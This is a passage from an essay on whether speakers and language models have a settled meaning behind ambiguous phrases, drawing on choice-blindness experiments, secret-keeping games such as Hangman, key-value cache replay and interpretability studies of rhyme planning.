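Heeman and Hirst based their program on work by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, who in 1986 described referring as a joint activity. In their experiments, one person described tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, so that a partner could identify them. One speaker described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The partner asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The speaker agreed, so the description they settled on came from the partner.

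Heeman and Hirst summarise this process as a loop:

1. The speaker describes the referent.
2. One of the two people judges whether the description is good enough.
3. If it isn't, either of them changes it, and they go back to step 2.

The description can change with each exchange, but the referent stays the same. It had to stay the same in the tangram experiments too, because the task determined which figure the speaker was supposed to describe. The experiments show that two people can work out together how to describe something, but not that they can work out together which thing the speaker meant.

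Chi-Hé Elder and Michael Haugh make that stronger kind of claim in *The Interactional Achievement of Speaker Meaning* (2018). They treat a speaker's meaning as something the participants establish over several turns, as the listener responds and the speaker accepts or corrects the response. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) similarly holds that people construct meaning together as they interact, and rejects the idea that language simply transfers information from one person to another.

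These views explain Ruth's "I meant the other one" differently. If she had a plan, it included the small pan before Omar spoke, and her clarification is true only if it names the pan in the plan. If she and Omar establish the meaning together, her question needn't have been about either pan in particular until he had answered and she had responded. Her clarification is then more like a proposal, and once Omar accepts it, they both treat her question as about the small pan.

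Ruth's "No" is hard to explain on the second account. Omar has chosen a reading that her words allow, so if nothing was settled beforehand, it is unclear why she should reject it. On the plan theory, she rejects it simply because it doesn't match her own. But she may instead have wanted to fry a single egg and not thought about which pan to use until Omar mentioned the large one. Her purpose would then rule out his reading even though she had never chosen the small pan. The party guest who says "We should leave soon" and later has to decide who fits in the taxi is in much the same position. Someone staring at a strange object on top of the television is in a different position, having singled out the object before saying anything.

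### When people are wrong about their own choices

Even if Ruth had the small pan in mind, she might be wrong about it later. Psychologists have found that people can be bad at noticing when someone tells them they made a different choice from the one they recently made.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2005, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. The figure rises to no more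 than about 26% if it includes swaps they said afterwards they had suspected. For most of the swaps, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected.

The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported a similar result for moral opinions. They used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69% missed at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

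If people can sincerely explain choices they never made, a sincere "I meant the small one" could also be a reconstruction. But the detection rates don't measure how often such clarifications are wrong. The participants had no further use for the faces they chose, whereas Ruth still wants to cook something. They also held a photograph that looked like proof of their choice, and a listener who misunderstands rarely has such convincing evidence. The experimenters asked why participants had chosen a face, while Ruth only has to say which pan she meant, and people may remember that better than their reasons.

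An experiment on speech comes closer to her situation. Andreas Lind and colleagues (2014) had people name the colours of printed words while listening to their own voices through headphones. Occasionally the equipment substituted a recording of the same person naming a different colour, so they said one word and heard another. When the timing was best, participants missed about two thirds of the substitutions, and in 85% of those cases they took the substituted word for one they had said. Lind and colleagues concluded that speakers partly rely on hearing themselves to know what they have said.

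This counts against the idea that speakers always check their words against a detailed plan. It doesn't show that the participants lost track of the colour in front of them, which is the closer parallel to Ruth's pan. The method also can't swap one reading of an ambiguous word for another, because the two readings sound the same. Neither the experiment with faces nor the one with colour words can show whether people would notice if someone attributed the wrong reading to them.

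### Asking about someone else's words

In all these cases, speakers clarify their own words. A listener can also prompt a clarification by asking what the speaker meant, and language models can ask such questions too.

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared models with people in a building game set in a Minecraft-like world. The architect can see the target structure but can't place blocks, and the builder places them by following the architect's instructions. Madge and colleagues combined two existing sets of expert annotations for 100 dialogues from the game, one marking ambiguous references and the other marking clarification questions.

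The human players asked 182 clarification questions, but hardly ever because a reference was ambiguous. Of 40 ambiguous uses of expressions such as "this" and "that", only one occurred near the subject of a later clarification question. Builders instead asked about missing task details, such as a block's colour or which way a row should run. They also tended to build first and then check with a question such as "like that?"

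Going ahead without asking was often sensible. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" includes. But in one game the architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", and the builder went ahead and got it wrong. The architect had to add, "not the one you just placed". When Madge and colleagues gave a language model the same conversation up to that point, it asked whether the instruction was about a particular green block or the stack near the centre.

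In 16 cases, the ambiguity concerned something in the game world, and the human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question in five cases and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in three. The older Llama 2 asked none by default, but it asked three after seeing an example of step-by-step reasoning. The numbers are small, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The builder instructions also required the models to include a question if anything might be unclear, which could explain much of the difference from the human players.

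Asking for clarification doesn't help much if the questions are the wrong ones. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's description of one of three coloured grids and had them pick the right grid, or ask for clarification if they were unsure. GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of the easiest cases and 17% of the harder ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in about a quarter of cases regardless of difficulty, and only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a person answered its questions, its accuracy on those cases fell from 78% to 74%. More capable models have since come out, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models ask questions.

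Asking a good question about an instruction is a different ability from clarifying one's own words. To ask the question, a model has to recognise from the conversation and the arrangement of the blocks that the instruction allows more than one interpretation. The architect who says "not the one you just placed" is ruling out an interpretation of their own words, and the builder accepts this because the architect is supposed to know which block they meant. The architect probably did know, but hadn't noticed that "the previous one" could mean another block. A model could spot every ambiguity in a user's instructions and still have to guess what it meant when the user asks about an ambiguity in its own words.

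## What a language model carries from one turn to the next

The architect in the building game could say "not the one you just placed" because they remembered which block they had in mind. A language model has no such memory. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, don't change during a conversation. Each new turn starts from the transcript, sometimes with stored results of earlier computation on it. If the model selected a reading of "She left the company in a strong position", its later answer can draw on that selection only if the model can recover it from the transcript or the stored results.

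### Attention and the key-value cache

Models pass information between tokens by a computation called *attention*. At each layer, the model turns every token's activations into three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. To update token i, the model compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and gives each of those tokens a share:

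aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), where m runs from 1 to i

It then mixes the values in those proportions:

outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

The product qᵢ · kⱼ is a single number that is higher when the query matches the key better, and d is the length of each list. The exponential function makes every share positive, and the division makes the shares add to 1. With only two tokens and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value. A model does this calculation many times in parallel at each layer.

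Adding text to the end of a conversation doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the software can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. When the user asks "Which did you mean?", the model compares the queries of the new tokens with the stored keys of the earlier sentence. The stored values can then pass on what the model computed about that sentence while writing it, possibly including a reading of it.

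*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that Llama-3-70B answers questions about stories in roughly this way. As the model processes a story, it links each character with an object and its state. When a later question mentions the character and the object, the model looks back for a pointer to the right state and follows it to the word for that state.

The cache saves time, but the model could recompute everything in it. At the bottom layer, a token's activations depend only on the token and its position. At each higher layer, they depend on the activations one layer down for that token and the ones before it, so every key and value depends only on the weights and the tokens so far. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes the same order of events: the tokens determine the model's state, the state determines the scores for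 the next token, and only then does sampling introduce chance. The sampled token is added to the transcript, so the transcript records the outcome of every random choice.

If a server deletes the cache and later runs the same model on the same tokens, it recomputes the earlier states, apart from numerical differences. These arise because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The differences are normally tiny, though they could change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

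### Replay and fresh inference

Rebuilding the cache repeats the earlier computation, because the model hasn't changed since. If it represented the company as the thing in a strong position when it wrote the sentence, it will do so again when it processes the sentence in the next turn. This differs from a person rereading an old letter, who doesn't get back the state of mind in which they wrote it because they have changed.

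The model can also make a *fresh inference*. It can use the activations at the tokens of the user's question and of the reply to work out from the words which reading is more likely. Suppose the user writes, "I'm updating her CV. Which did you mean?" The mention of a CV may push a fresh inference towards the reading on which the woman was well placed. It can't affect the states belonging to the original sentence, because those depend only on the tokens up to that point. Both processes happen in the same run through the layers, and a reply may mix them. To show that the reply depends on the earlier states, researchers need experiments that alter those states. A later section describes such experiments.

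A rebuilt state can arguably support a report, even though it reaches the answer by way of the words and Lindsey's internality condition, read strictly, would exclude it. Whether a server still has the original cache can depend on how long the user took to reply, and the answer is the same either way. It would be odd if "I meant the company" were a report when the user replied within a minute but a reconstruction when they replied an hour later. The important difference is between an answer that depends on the restored reading and one that depends on a new guess.

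Replay also means that two runs of one model have the same states if all their tokens match. The runs therefore can't mean different things by the same sentence, whereas two people can, even after identical conversations. The user still can't tell from the ambiguous sentence which reading, if any, lay behind it, but anyone with the weights and the full transcript could rebuild the state and examine it.

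### What breaks the replay

Replay requires the same tokens and weights. Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the software may remove it before the next turn. Suppose the trace for the paragraph about the chief executive contained the note "end on how healthy the firm is". The keys and values of the ambiguous sentence would then have depended on that note. If the note is gone in the next turn, the model processes the sentence without it and may arrive at the other reading. The same dependence affects cost, and Anthropic's *Context editing* warns developers that clearing reasoning from a conversation invalidates the stored cache from that point on.

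*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* includes an example from Gemini 3 in November 2025. The summary of its reasoning in the first turn showed that it had chosen "GALAXY" as the secret word. By the time the player asked whether the word had an A, Gemini 3 had lost the text that recorded this choice. It wrote a new trace that gave the word as "JUNGLE" and told the player that there was no A.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed how they handle reasoning from earlier turns. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the company's API, the interface through which developers' software uses the models, automatically removed this reasoning. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* listed many models for which the API keeps it. OpenAI changed its default for handling earlier reasoning with GPT-5.6.

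| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | left out |
| GPT-5.6 models | kept |
| Claude Opus models before Opus 4.5, Sonnet models before Sonnet 4.6, Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5 | removed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | kept |

Developers can override these defaults on models that allow it, but the model can use old reasoning only if the developer's software sends that reasoning back or refers to a stored copy. *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next response?*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes documentation stating that Gemini has no access to thoughts from previous turns. The post dates from March 2026 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about Gemini 4.

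When the software keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, the model works from a longer transcript than the user sees. Two conversations can then look identical to the user while the model's states differ. The model may also have a note of what it meant, much as Anscombe's shopper still has the list in hand, although the reasoning may never have mentioned the ambiguity.

In a long conversation, the model may lose the text it is asked to clarify. Anthropic offers developers *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation nears its length limit. If the paragraph is summarized as having "ended with the company's good prospects", the model will probably say that it meant the company. The summary might reflect the original reading, because whichever model wrote it had the full text, but it might equally contain a new guess. The model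 can't rebuild the states behind the original sentence from the summary alone. Chat applications can also drop the oldest messages, as Anthropic notes of claude.ai, and then the sentence itself may be missing.

If the model changes mid-conversation, replaying the earlier tokens no longer reproduces the earlier states, because different weights give different states for the same tokens. The user may not notice the change. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, can switch models mid-conversation. The new model receives the visible text but often can't use the old model's reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the API leaves it out until the conversation returns to Fable. OpenAI lets models within the GPT-5.6 family reuse one another's reasoning but doesn't pass it between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If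 Opus answers "I meant the company" about a sentence that Fable wrote, the answer is at best a good reader's interpretation, unless the visible text already settles what the sentence referred to.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

Researchers have mostly tested what models carry between turns by asking them to keep a secret. The idea goes back to the game of twenty questions in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where regenerating the chatbot's last reply may reveal a different object. The paper uses the game as an illustration and doesn't report how often the object changes. It also notes that this is easily fixed by having the chatbot record the object in a hidden monologue or, in coded form, in the visible dialogue.

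Shkolnikov tested the observation in a controlled experiment on two models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at this point and therefore the same state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When the models later had to say which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

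In a second version, the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned about 99.9% probability to that option. Shkolnikov also picked an option by sampling and added it to the conversation, and the models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time. The models could therefore stick to a secret choice reliably once it was in the text.

The experiment bears on an earlier study by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They had models choose secretly from ten numbers or ten objects and then answer yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they made a copy of the conversation and asked in the copy which target the model had selected, so that the probe didn't affect the main game. The named target changed often:

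| Model | Changes per turn, numbers | Changes per turn, objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drifted. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no goal to drift, since each probe adds a question and shows only what the model favours after processing it. In Shkolnikov's own experiments, similar drift appeared when the models had no recorded choice and nearly disappeared when they had one. The objection applies equally to asking a model "Which did you mean?", because the question also puts the model in a new state, and the answer comes from that state.

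### The number game

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematical evidence that a model had secretly chosen a number. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then wrote the model's reply for it, claiming that it had thought of a number, and asked about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They ran 200 separate trials for each number.

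Suppose a player has chosen exactly one number, X, before hearing the question, and answers honestly. The player then says yes to the question about i only if X is i, so the probability of a yes is P(X = i). The player must have chosen one of the ten numbers, so these probabilities add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(X = 1) + P(X = 2) + … + P(X = 10) = 1

This holds even for a player with a strong favourite. Someone who chooses seven in 60% of games will say yes to seven in 60% of the trials that ask about it, and the yes rates for the other nine numbers will add up to 40%.

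The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to satisfying the rule:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers in 200 trials | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

The yes rates for each number, based on 217 yes answers and 200 trials per number, sum to 1.085. The standard error of the sum is about 0.06, so this is compatible with a true value of exactly 1. The peak at seven also resembles people's tendency to favour seven when asked to pick a number.

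Even so, GPT-4o can't have picked a different number in each trial. The text was the same in all 2,000 trials until the question named a number, so the model's state was the same too. If that state had contained a single number, GPT-4o, answering honestly, would have said yes to that number every time and no to the other nine. Instead it said yes to seven in 121 of 200 trials and to six in 40. The variation came from sampling the answers after the question. The ten probabilities of a yes could add up to 1 even if GPT-4o had not chosen a number.

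Changing the range of numbers confirms that the result was a coincidence. For the same version of GPT-4o, the sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, 1.6 with five, 0.92 with seven, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty. With three numbers, the model answered yes to each about 73% of the time on average, which an honest player with one number in mind could not do.

When Huang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.1, which removes most of the randomness, the model answered yes to seven in 89.5% of trials and the sum was 0.985. So the model consistently favoured seven. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether it had settled on seven beforehand or only tended to say yes when asked about seven.

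A sum far from 1 is more informative, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 all scored 0 because they said no to every number. If they had a number in mind, at least one of those answers was wrong. They may have had none, or they may have been hiding it, since the instructions told them not to say it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models treated each question as a guess that would probably be wrong, as nine guesses in ten are.

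Another of their experiments shows how convincing an invented memory can be. It used a magic trick in which a player thinks of four numbers, rearranges them, sets one aside and removes others until one is left. If the player follows the steps, the last number always matches the one set aside. The researchers again wrote the model's replies along the way, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers." They then asked the model for the last number and whether it remembered the one it had set aside.

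Most models without a reasoning trace gave matching numbers less than 10% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a trace, did so in all 150 trials, and o3-mini did so in 145. Neither wrote any reasoning before the final question, so they must have made up four numbers at that point and worked through the steps from the beginning, though a user would have thought they were remembering a number chosen earlier.

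### Contradictions in the yes-no game

In Huang and colleagues' *yes-no game*, a model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as "Is the object heavier than an elephant?" The model contradicts itself when no object on the researchers' list fits all its answers. A player who has an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question. A player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

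GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o got through 13.5% of its games and lasted 75 questions on average. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control conditions suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| What GPT-4o received | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Only the instructions | 13.5% |
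| The correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on | 3% |
| The name of its object at every step | 21% |
| Both | 27.5% |

GPT-4o contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games even when its object was named at every step and the correct rankings were available. Much of the inconsistency must therefore have come from making the comparisons over a long conversation. A model that checks its earlier answers carefully can also finish a game without contradicting itself or ever choosing an object. So winning the Twenty Questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), which a model loses if it contradicts itself, wouldn't show that the model had a secret word.

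### The Hangman theorem and a model that always picks "planet"

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* goes further and offers a proof that some chatbots cannot keep a secret. It concerns a *public-only* agent, whose replies depend on nothing but the visible conversation, and sets two requirements:

1. There is some fixed secret word such that the agent's reply in every round is the correct one for that word.
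2. Until the rules of the game leave only one possible word, the visible conversation is compatible with at least one other.

According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the conversation so far fits two words, such as "planet" and "jungle", and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "jungle". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same probability of saying yes in both, and it can't be certain to answer correctly in each. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the agent would sometimes be wrong.

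An agent that uses "planet" every time someone starts a game of Hangman with a particular opening message would be a counterexample to the theorem as worded. It draws six blanks, then says yes to A and no to J. Its replies depend only on the visible conversation and always fit one fixed word, so it meets the first requirement. It also meets the second, because "jungle" still fits everything the player has seen just after it draws the blanks.

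The proof wrongly assumes that this agent's secret could have been "jungle" in the same conversation. The argument does show that a public-only agent can't keep a secret that varies between games while the visible conversation stays the same. Such an agent could still use different words in different games if a fixed rule derived each word from the opening message. The player wouldn't know the rule and would find the game fair.

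Real models have a weak version of this habit. When the researchers asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS-120B most often gave "planet", GPT-OSS-20B "python" and Qwen3-235B "apple". To find out whether such preferences were enough for a consistent game, they used a forking test:

1. A program plays Hangman with the model for four turns.
2. The researchers copy the conversation into several branches.
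3. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word.
4. In the other branches, they ask about five candidates that fit the clues, including the revealed word, one per branch.
5. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and hasn't given the word away earlier.

They ran 50 games for each model, first with only the public conversation and then with the model's reasoning from earlier turns kept:

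| Model | Public conversation only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% |

These models didn't behave like the agent that always picks "planet", though they could have in principle. GPT-OSS-120B often said yes to several candidates, and forking its conversation after two, six or eight turns made little difference. Four memory systems that save and retrieve notes on the conversation didn't help much, with scores from 0% to 14%, because they stored the player's guesses and the rules but not the word. A short private notebook that a separate step updated after every turn worked far better. With the simplest kind, which rewrites the whole notebook each time, the four models scored between 76% and 100%.

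Keeping the reasoning worked less well when the secret was a medical condition and the model played a patient. GPT-OSS-120B passed in 54% of those games and Qwen3-32B in 16%. Qwen3-32B tended to reveal the condition during the conversation, which counts as a failure even if the model remembers it.

The Hangman results come from open models that OpenAI and Alibaba released in 2025, and Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Shkolnikov's experiments show the same pattern in two models from 2026. But the public-only condition is now less typical of how people use the leading models, because recent Claude models and GPT-5.6 keep their earlier reasoning by default. If such a model writes "planet" in its reasoning, it can read the word again in the next turn, so the failures in the public-only column don't apply to it. It could still fail if it never writes a word down, or if the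 conversation moves to a model that can't read its reasoning.

### Why an ambiguous phrase is different from a secret

The secret word in these games is arbitrary, since nothing in a request to play Hangman favours "planet" over "jungle". One run of the model could settle on a different word from another only if a random event selected it, and the model's only random events are the ones that pick tokens. A run that hasn't generated a secret word as a token therefore hasn't made a choice of word that distinguishes it from other runs.

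The transcript and the weights can determine how a model reads a sentence, without any random choice. If the paragraph about the chief executive was about the firm's growth, debts and new markets, those tokens could lead the model to represent the company as the thing in a strong position in every run that contains them. Replay would then restore that reading exactly, just as it restores the word of the agent that always picks "planet". The games show only that a model can't carry over a choice that the tokens don't determine, so they have no bearing on a reading of this kind.

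Models can also settle something internally before it appears in the text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measured which final answer a model favored while it was still writing the text before that answer. The model's preference usually became stable before the answer appeared, and it matched the eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. The tokens written so far had already determined the preference without stating it. A reading of an ambiguous phrase could be settled in the same sense without the model ever writing "I mean the company".

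None of this shows that the model settled on one reading. The paragraph might have been equally about the firm and the woman's career, and the model might have written "in a strong position" without favouring either. Replay would then restore a state that favoured neither, and the answer to "Which did you mean?" would depend on how the model interpreted the question.

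## Does the model settle on one reading when it writes the words?

Replay can restore the reading behind "She left the company in a strong position" only if the model had one when it wrote the sentence. One way to look for a reading is to check how the model would have continued. Another is to examine its activations, as researchers have done for ambiguous words, rhymes and the links models make between names and facts. None of the experiments described here uses a sentence quite like the one about the company, so they apply to it only by analogy.

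### Resampling from the ambiguous phrase

The behavioural test is to stop the model just after "in a strong position", generate many continuations from that point and sort them by the reading they fit. "Profits had doubled and the firm had no debts" fits the company reading. "Two rivals had already offered her a seat on the board" fits the reading in which the woman was well placed. "Her successor starts in May" fits both, so it counts as undecided.

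The numbers below are invented. They show what 100 continuations might look like after each of three versions of the paragraph:

| What the paragraph was about | Company | Woman | Undecided | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the firm | 72 | 8 | 20 | 0.47 bits |
| The firm and her career equally | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1 bit |
| Only the firm's finances | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 bits |

The *entropy* measures how evenly the continuations divide between the two readings, leaving out the undecided ones. It is 0 bits when they all fit one reading and 1 bit when they split equally. In the first row, 72 of the 80 decided continuations fit the company reading, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1:

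H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

Saparina and Lapata reason similarly about users' requests. If a model recognises that a question is ambiguous, it should give the possible answers comparable probabilities, so several of them should appear when it answers the question many times.

A lopsided split among the continuations shows a *disposition*, a tendency to continue in one way, but it doesn't yet show that anything selected the company reading. As in the number game, all 100 continuations start from the same state, so the model can't have meant the company in 72 of them and the woman in eight.

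The paragraph's topic alone could also produce the 90% share. After several sentences about a firm's finances, the next one will probably be about finances too, however the model reads "in a strong position". Researchers could check this by replacing the ambiguous sentence with "She left the company in June". If the next sentence were still about the firm's health nine times as often as about the woman's prospects, the original share would be no evidence of how the model read the phrase.

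An even split doesn't rule out a settled reading either. A writer who meant the company could still go on to mention the job offers the woman received. A split of 80 to 0 doesn't show when the preference formed. The model may have written "in a strong position" because many such paragraphs end that way, and settled on the company only in the next sentence. A clarification can report a reading only if that reading helped produce the phrase, and researchers have to look inside the model to show that it did.

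### Invented words in small models

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) compared ambiguous words with general ones in models small enough to train from scratch. They made 48 altered versions of a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories by replacing pairs of words with single invented words. An invented homonym replaced two words with very different meanings, so "structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmalade". An invented general term replaced two words for similar things, so "papango" stood for both "mango" and "papaya". They trained a separate six-layer model on each altered version and on the two originals. All 50 models used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

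To test what the invented words meant to the models, the researchers used versions in which they had replaced only half the occurrences of each original word. These models had therefore learned "marmalade" as well as "structalade". The researchers gave them sentences such as these:

- Neutral: "This is another structalade, like the other one."
- Disambiguated: "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade."
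- Reference: "This is another marmalade, like the other one."

They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence, after every layer, and compared them by *cosine similarity*, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. They then calculated how far the extra word moved the sentence towards the matching reference sentence, averaged over the two meanings:

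shift = ½ [(cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)) + (cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂))]

Here x₀ is the neutral sentence, x₁ and x₂ are the sentences that add one original word or the other, and y₁ and y₂ are the reference sentences. Suppose that adding "marmalade" raises the similarity to the marmalade sentence from 0.60 to 0.75, and adding "structure" raises the similarity to the structure sentence from 0.50 to 0.55. The shift is then ½ (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.10. (These numbers are also invented.)

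The homonyms shifted in the middle layers, but the general terms didn't. Regneri and colleagues conclude that the models disambiguate homonyms and leave general terms underspecified. To explain the result for general terms, they suggest that "mango" may be so similar to "papango" that a shift would be hard to detect, or that the models may leave the detail open when nothing later depends on it.

Neutral sentences are the better parallel for the sentence about the chief executive, because nothing in them indicates which meaning applies. The homonyms there leaned towards whichever original word was more common in the training text. This again shows a disposition, but not that the models had selected a meaning.

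The extra word may also cause part of the shift. The disambiguated sentence contains "marmalade", and the researchers measured the activations after that word, so they could resemble those of the marmalade sentence even if the model's understanding of "structalade" didn't change. The general terms are only a partial check on this, because the "papango" sentence may have been close to the "mango" sentence from the start.

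The models were reading these sentences rather than writing them, but that doesn't matter because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens. A more important limitation is that the models had only six layers and were trained only on recipes or children's stories. Regneri and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other kinds of model but say this still needs to be checked. They also didn't test grammatical ambiguity, as in "She left the company in a strong position".

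### Real words in larger models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied real ambiguous words in three models, the largest being Qwen2.5-32B. They put each word in two sentences, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", and measured how much the word's activations differed between the two.

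In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance between the activations for two uses of a homonym rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers, where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. The distance rose and fell similarly in the two smaller models. But the next-token predictions kept diverging until the last layers. Two uses of a word can therefore have similar activations in the late layers even though the model's predictions for them differ.

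Scott and colleagues also copied activations from one sentence into the other. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched its predictions for the sentence the activations came from. For homonyms in Qwen2.5-32B, the overlap was about 24% when they copied early layers, 66% to 69% for middle layers and 95% for late layers. The middle-layer result is better evidence that the model uses the distinction it has drawn, because after a late swap few layers remain that could change the prediction.

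These experiments show that context can give one word two different internal states, but each sentence was meant to make one sense clear, so they don't show what happens without such context. In some of the sentences, the clarifying words also come after "bank". A model that has written only "The bank" can't yet use "of the river". Likewise, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", another of the study's pairs, give identical activations at "bank" because they differ only after that word. A human speaker who says "the bank" usually knows which kind they mean. A model could be in a similar position only if its internal state already favored a continuation about the river when it wrote "bank".

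### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poems are a good place to look for this kind of planning because the end of a line has to rhyme with the line before. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Jacopin recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the researchers found activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written the second line. Suppressing both patterns and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the pattern for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

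The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Even in the poem about the carrot, two candidates were active at the line break, so the model may not have chosen between them. Its state after "in a strong position" could be similar, with both readings active and one stronger.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over "a" depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. Qwen3-14B usually got this right, while the smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned noun made the models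 that had succeeded less likely to write "an".

This is a clear case of an unspoken choice guiding a model's words, as a speaker's intention is supposed to. But the model planned only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large models in the same family seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a model's activations can contain information about a later word that the model doesn't use to produce it. They trained *probes*, simple programs that predict something from activations, to identify the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of the lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B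 it had almost no effect, because these models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. A probe that detected the company reading could be misleading in the same way if the model never used the information it detected.

Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this to limit where Anthropic's result applies, not to refute it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Part of the disagreement is about where in the text to look for a plan. According to Ma and Rui, that study found that in most of the models the last word of the first line guides the rhyme. A model can use that word to find a rhyme when it needs one, without having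 chosen the rhyme in advance.

### Settling a topic

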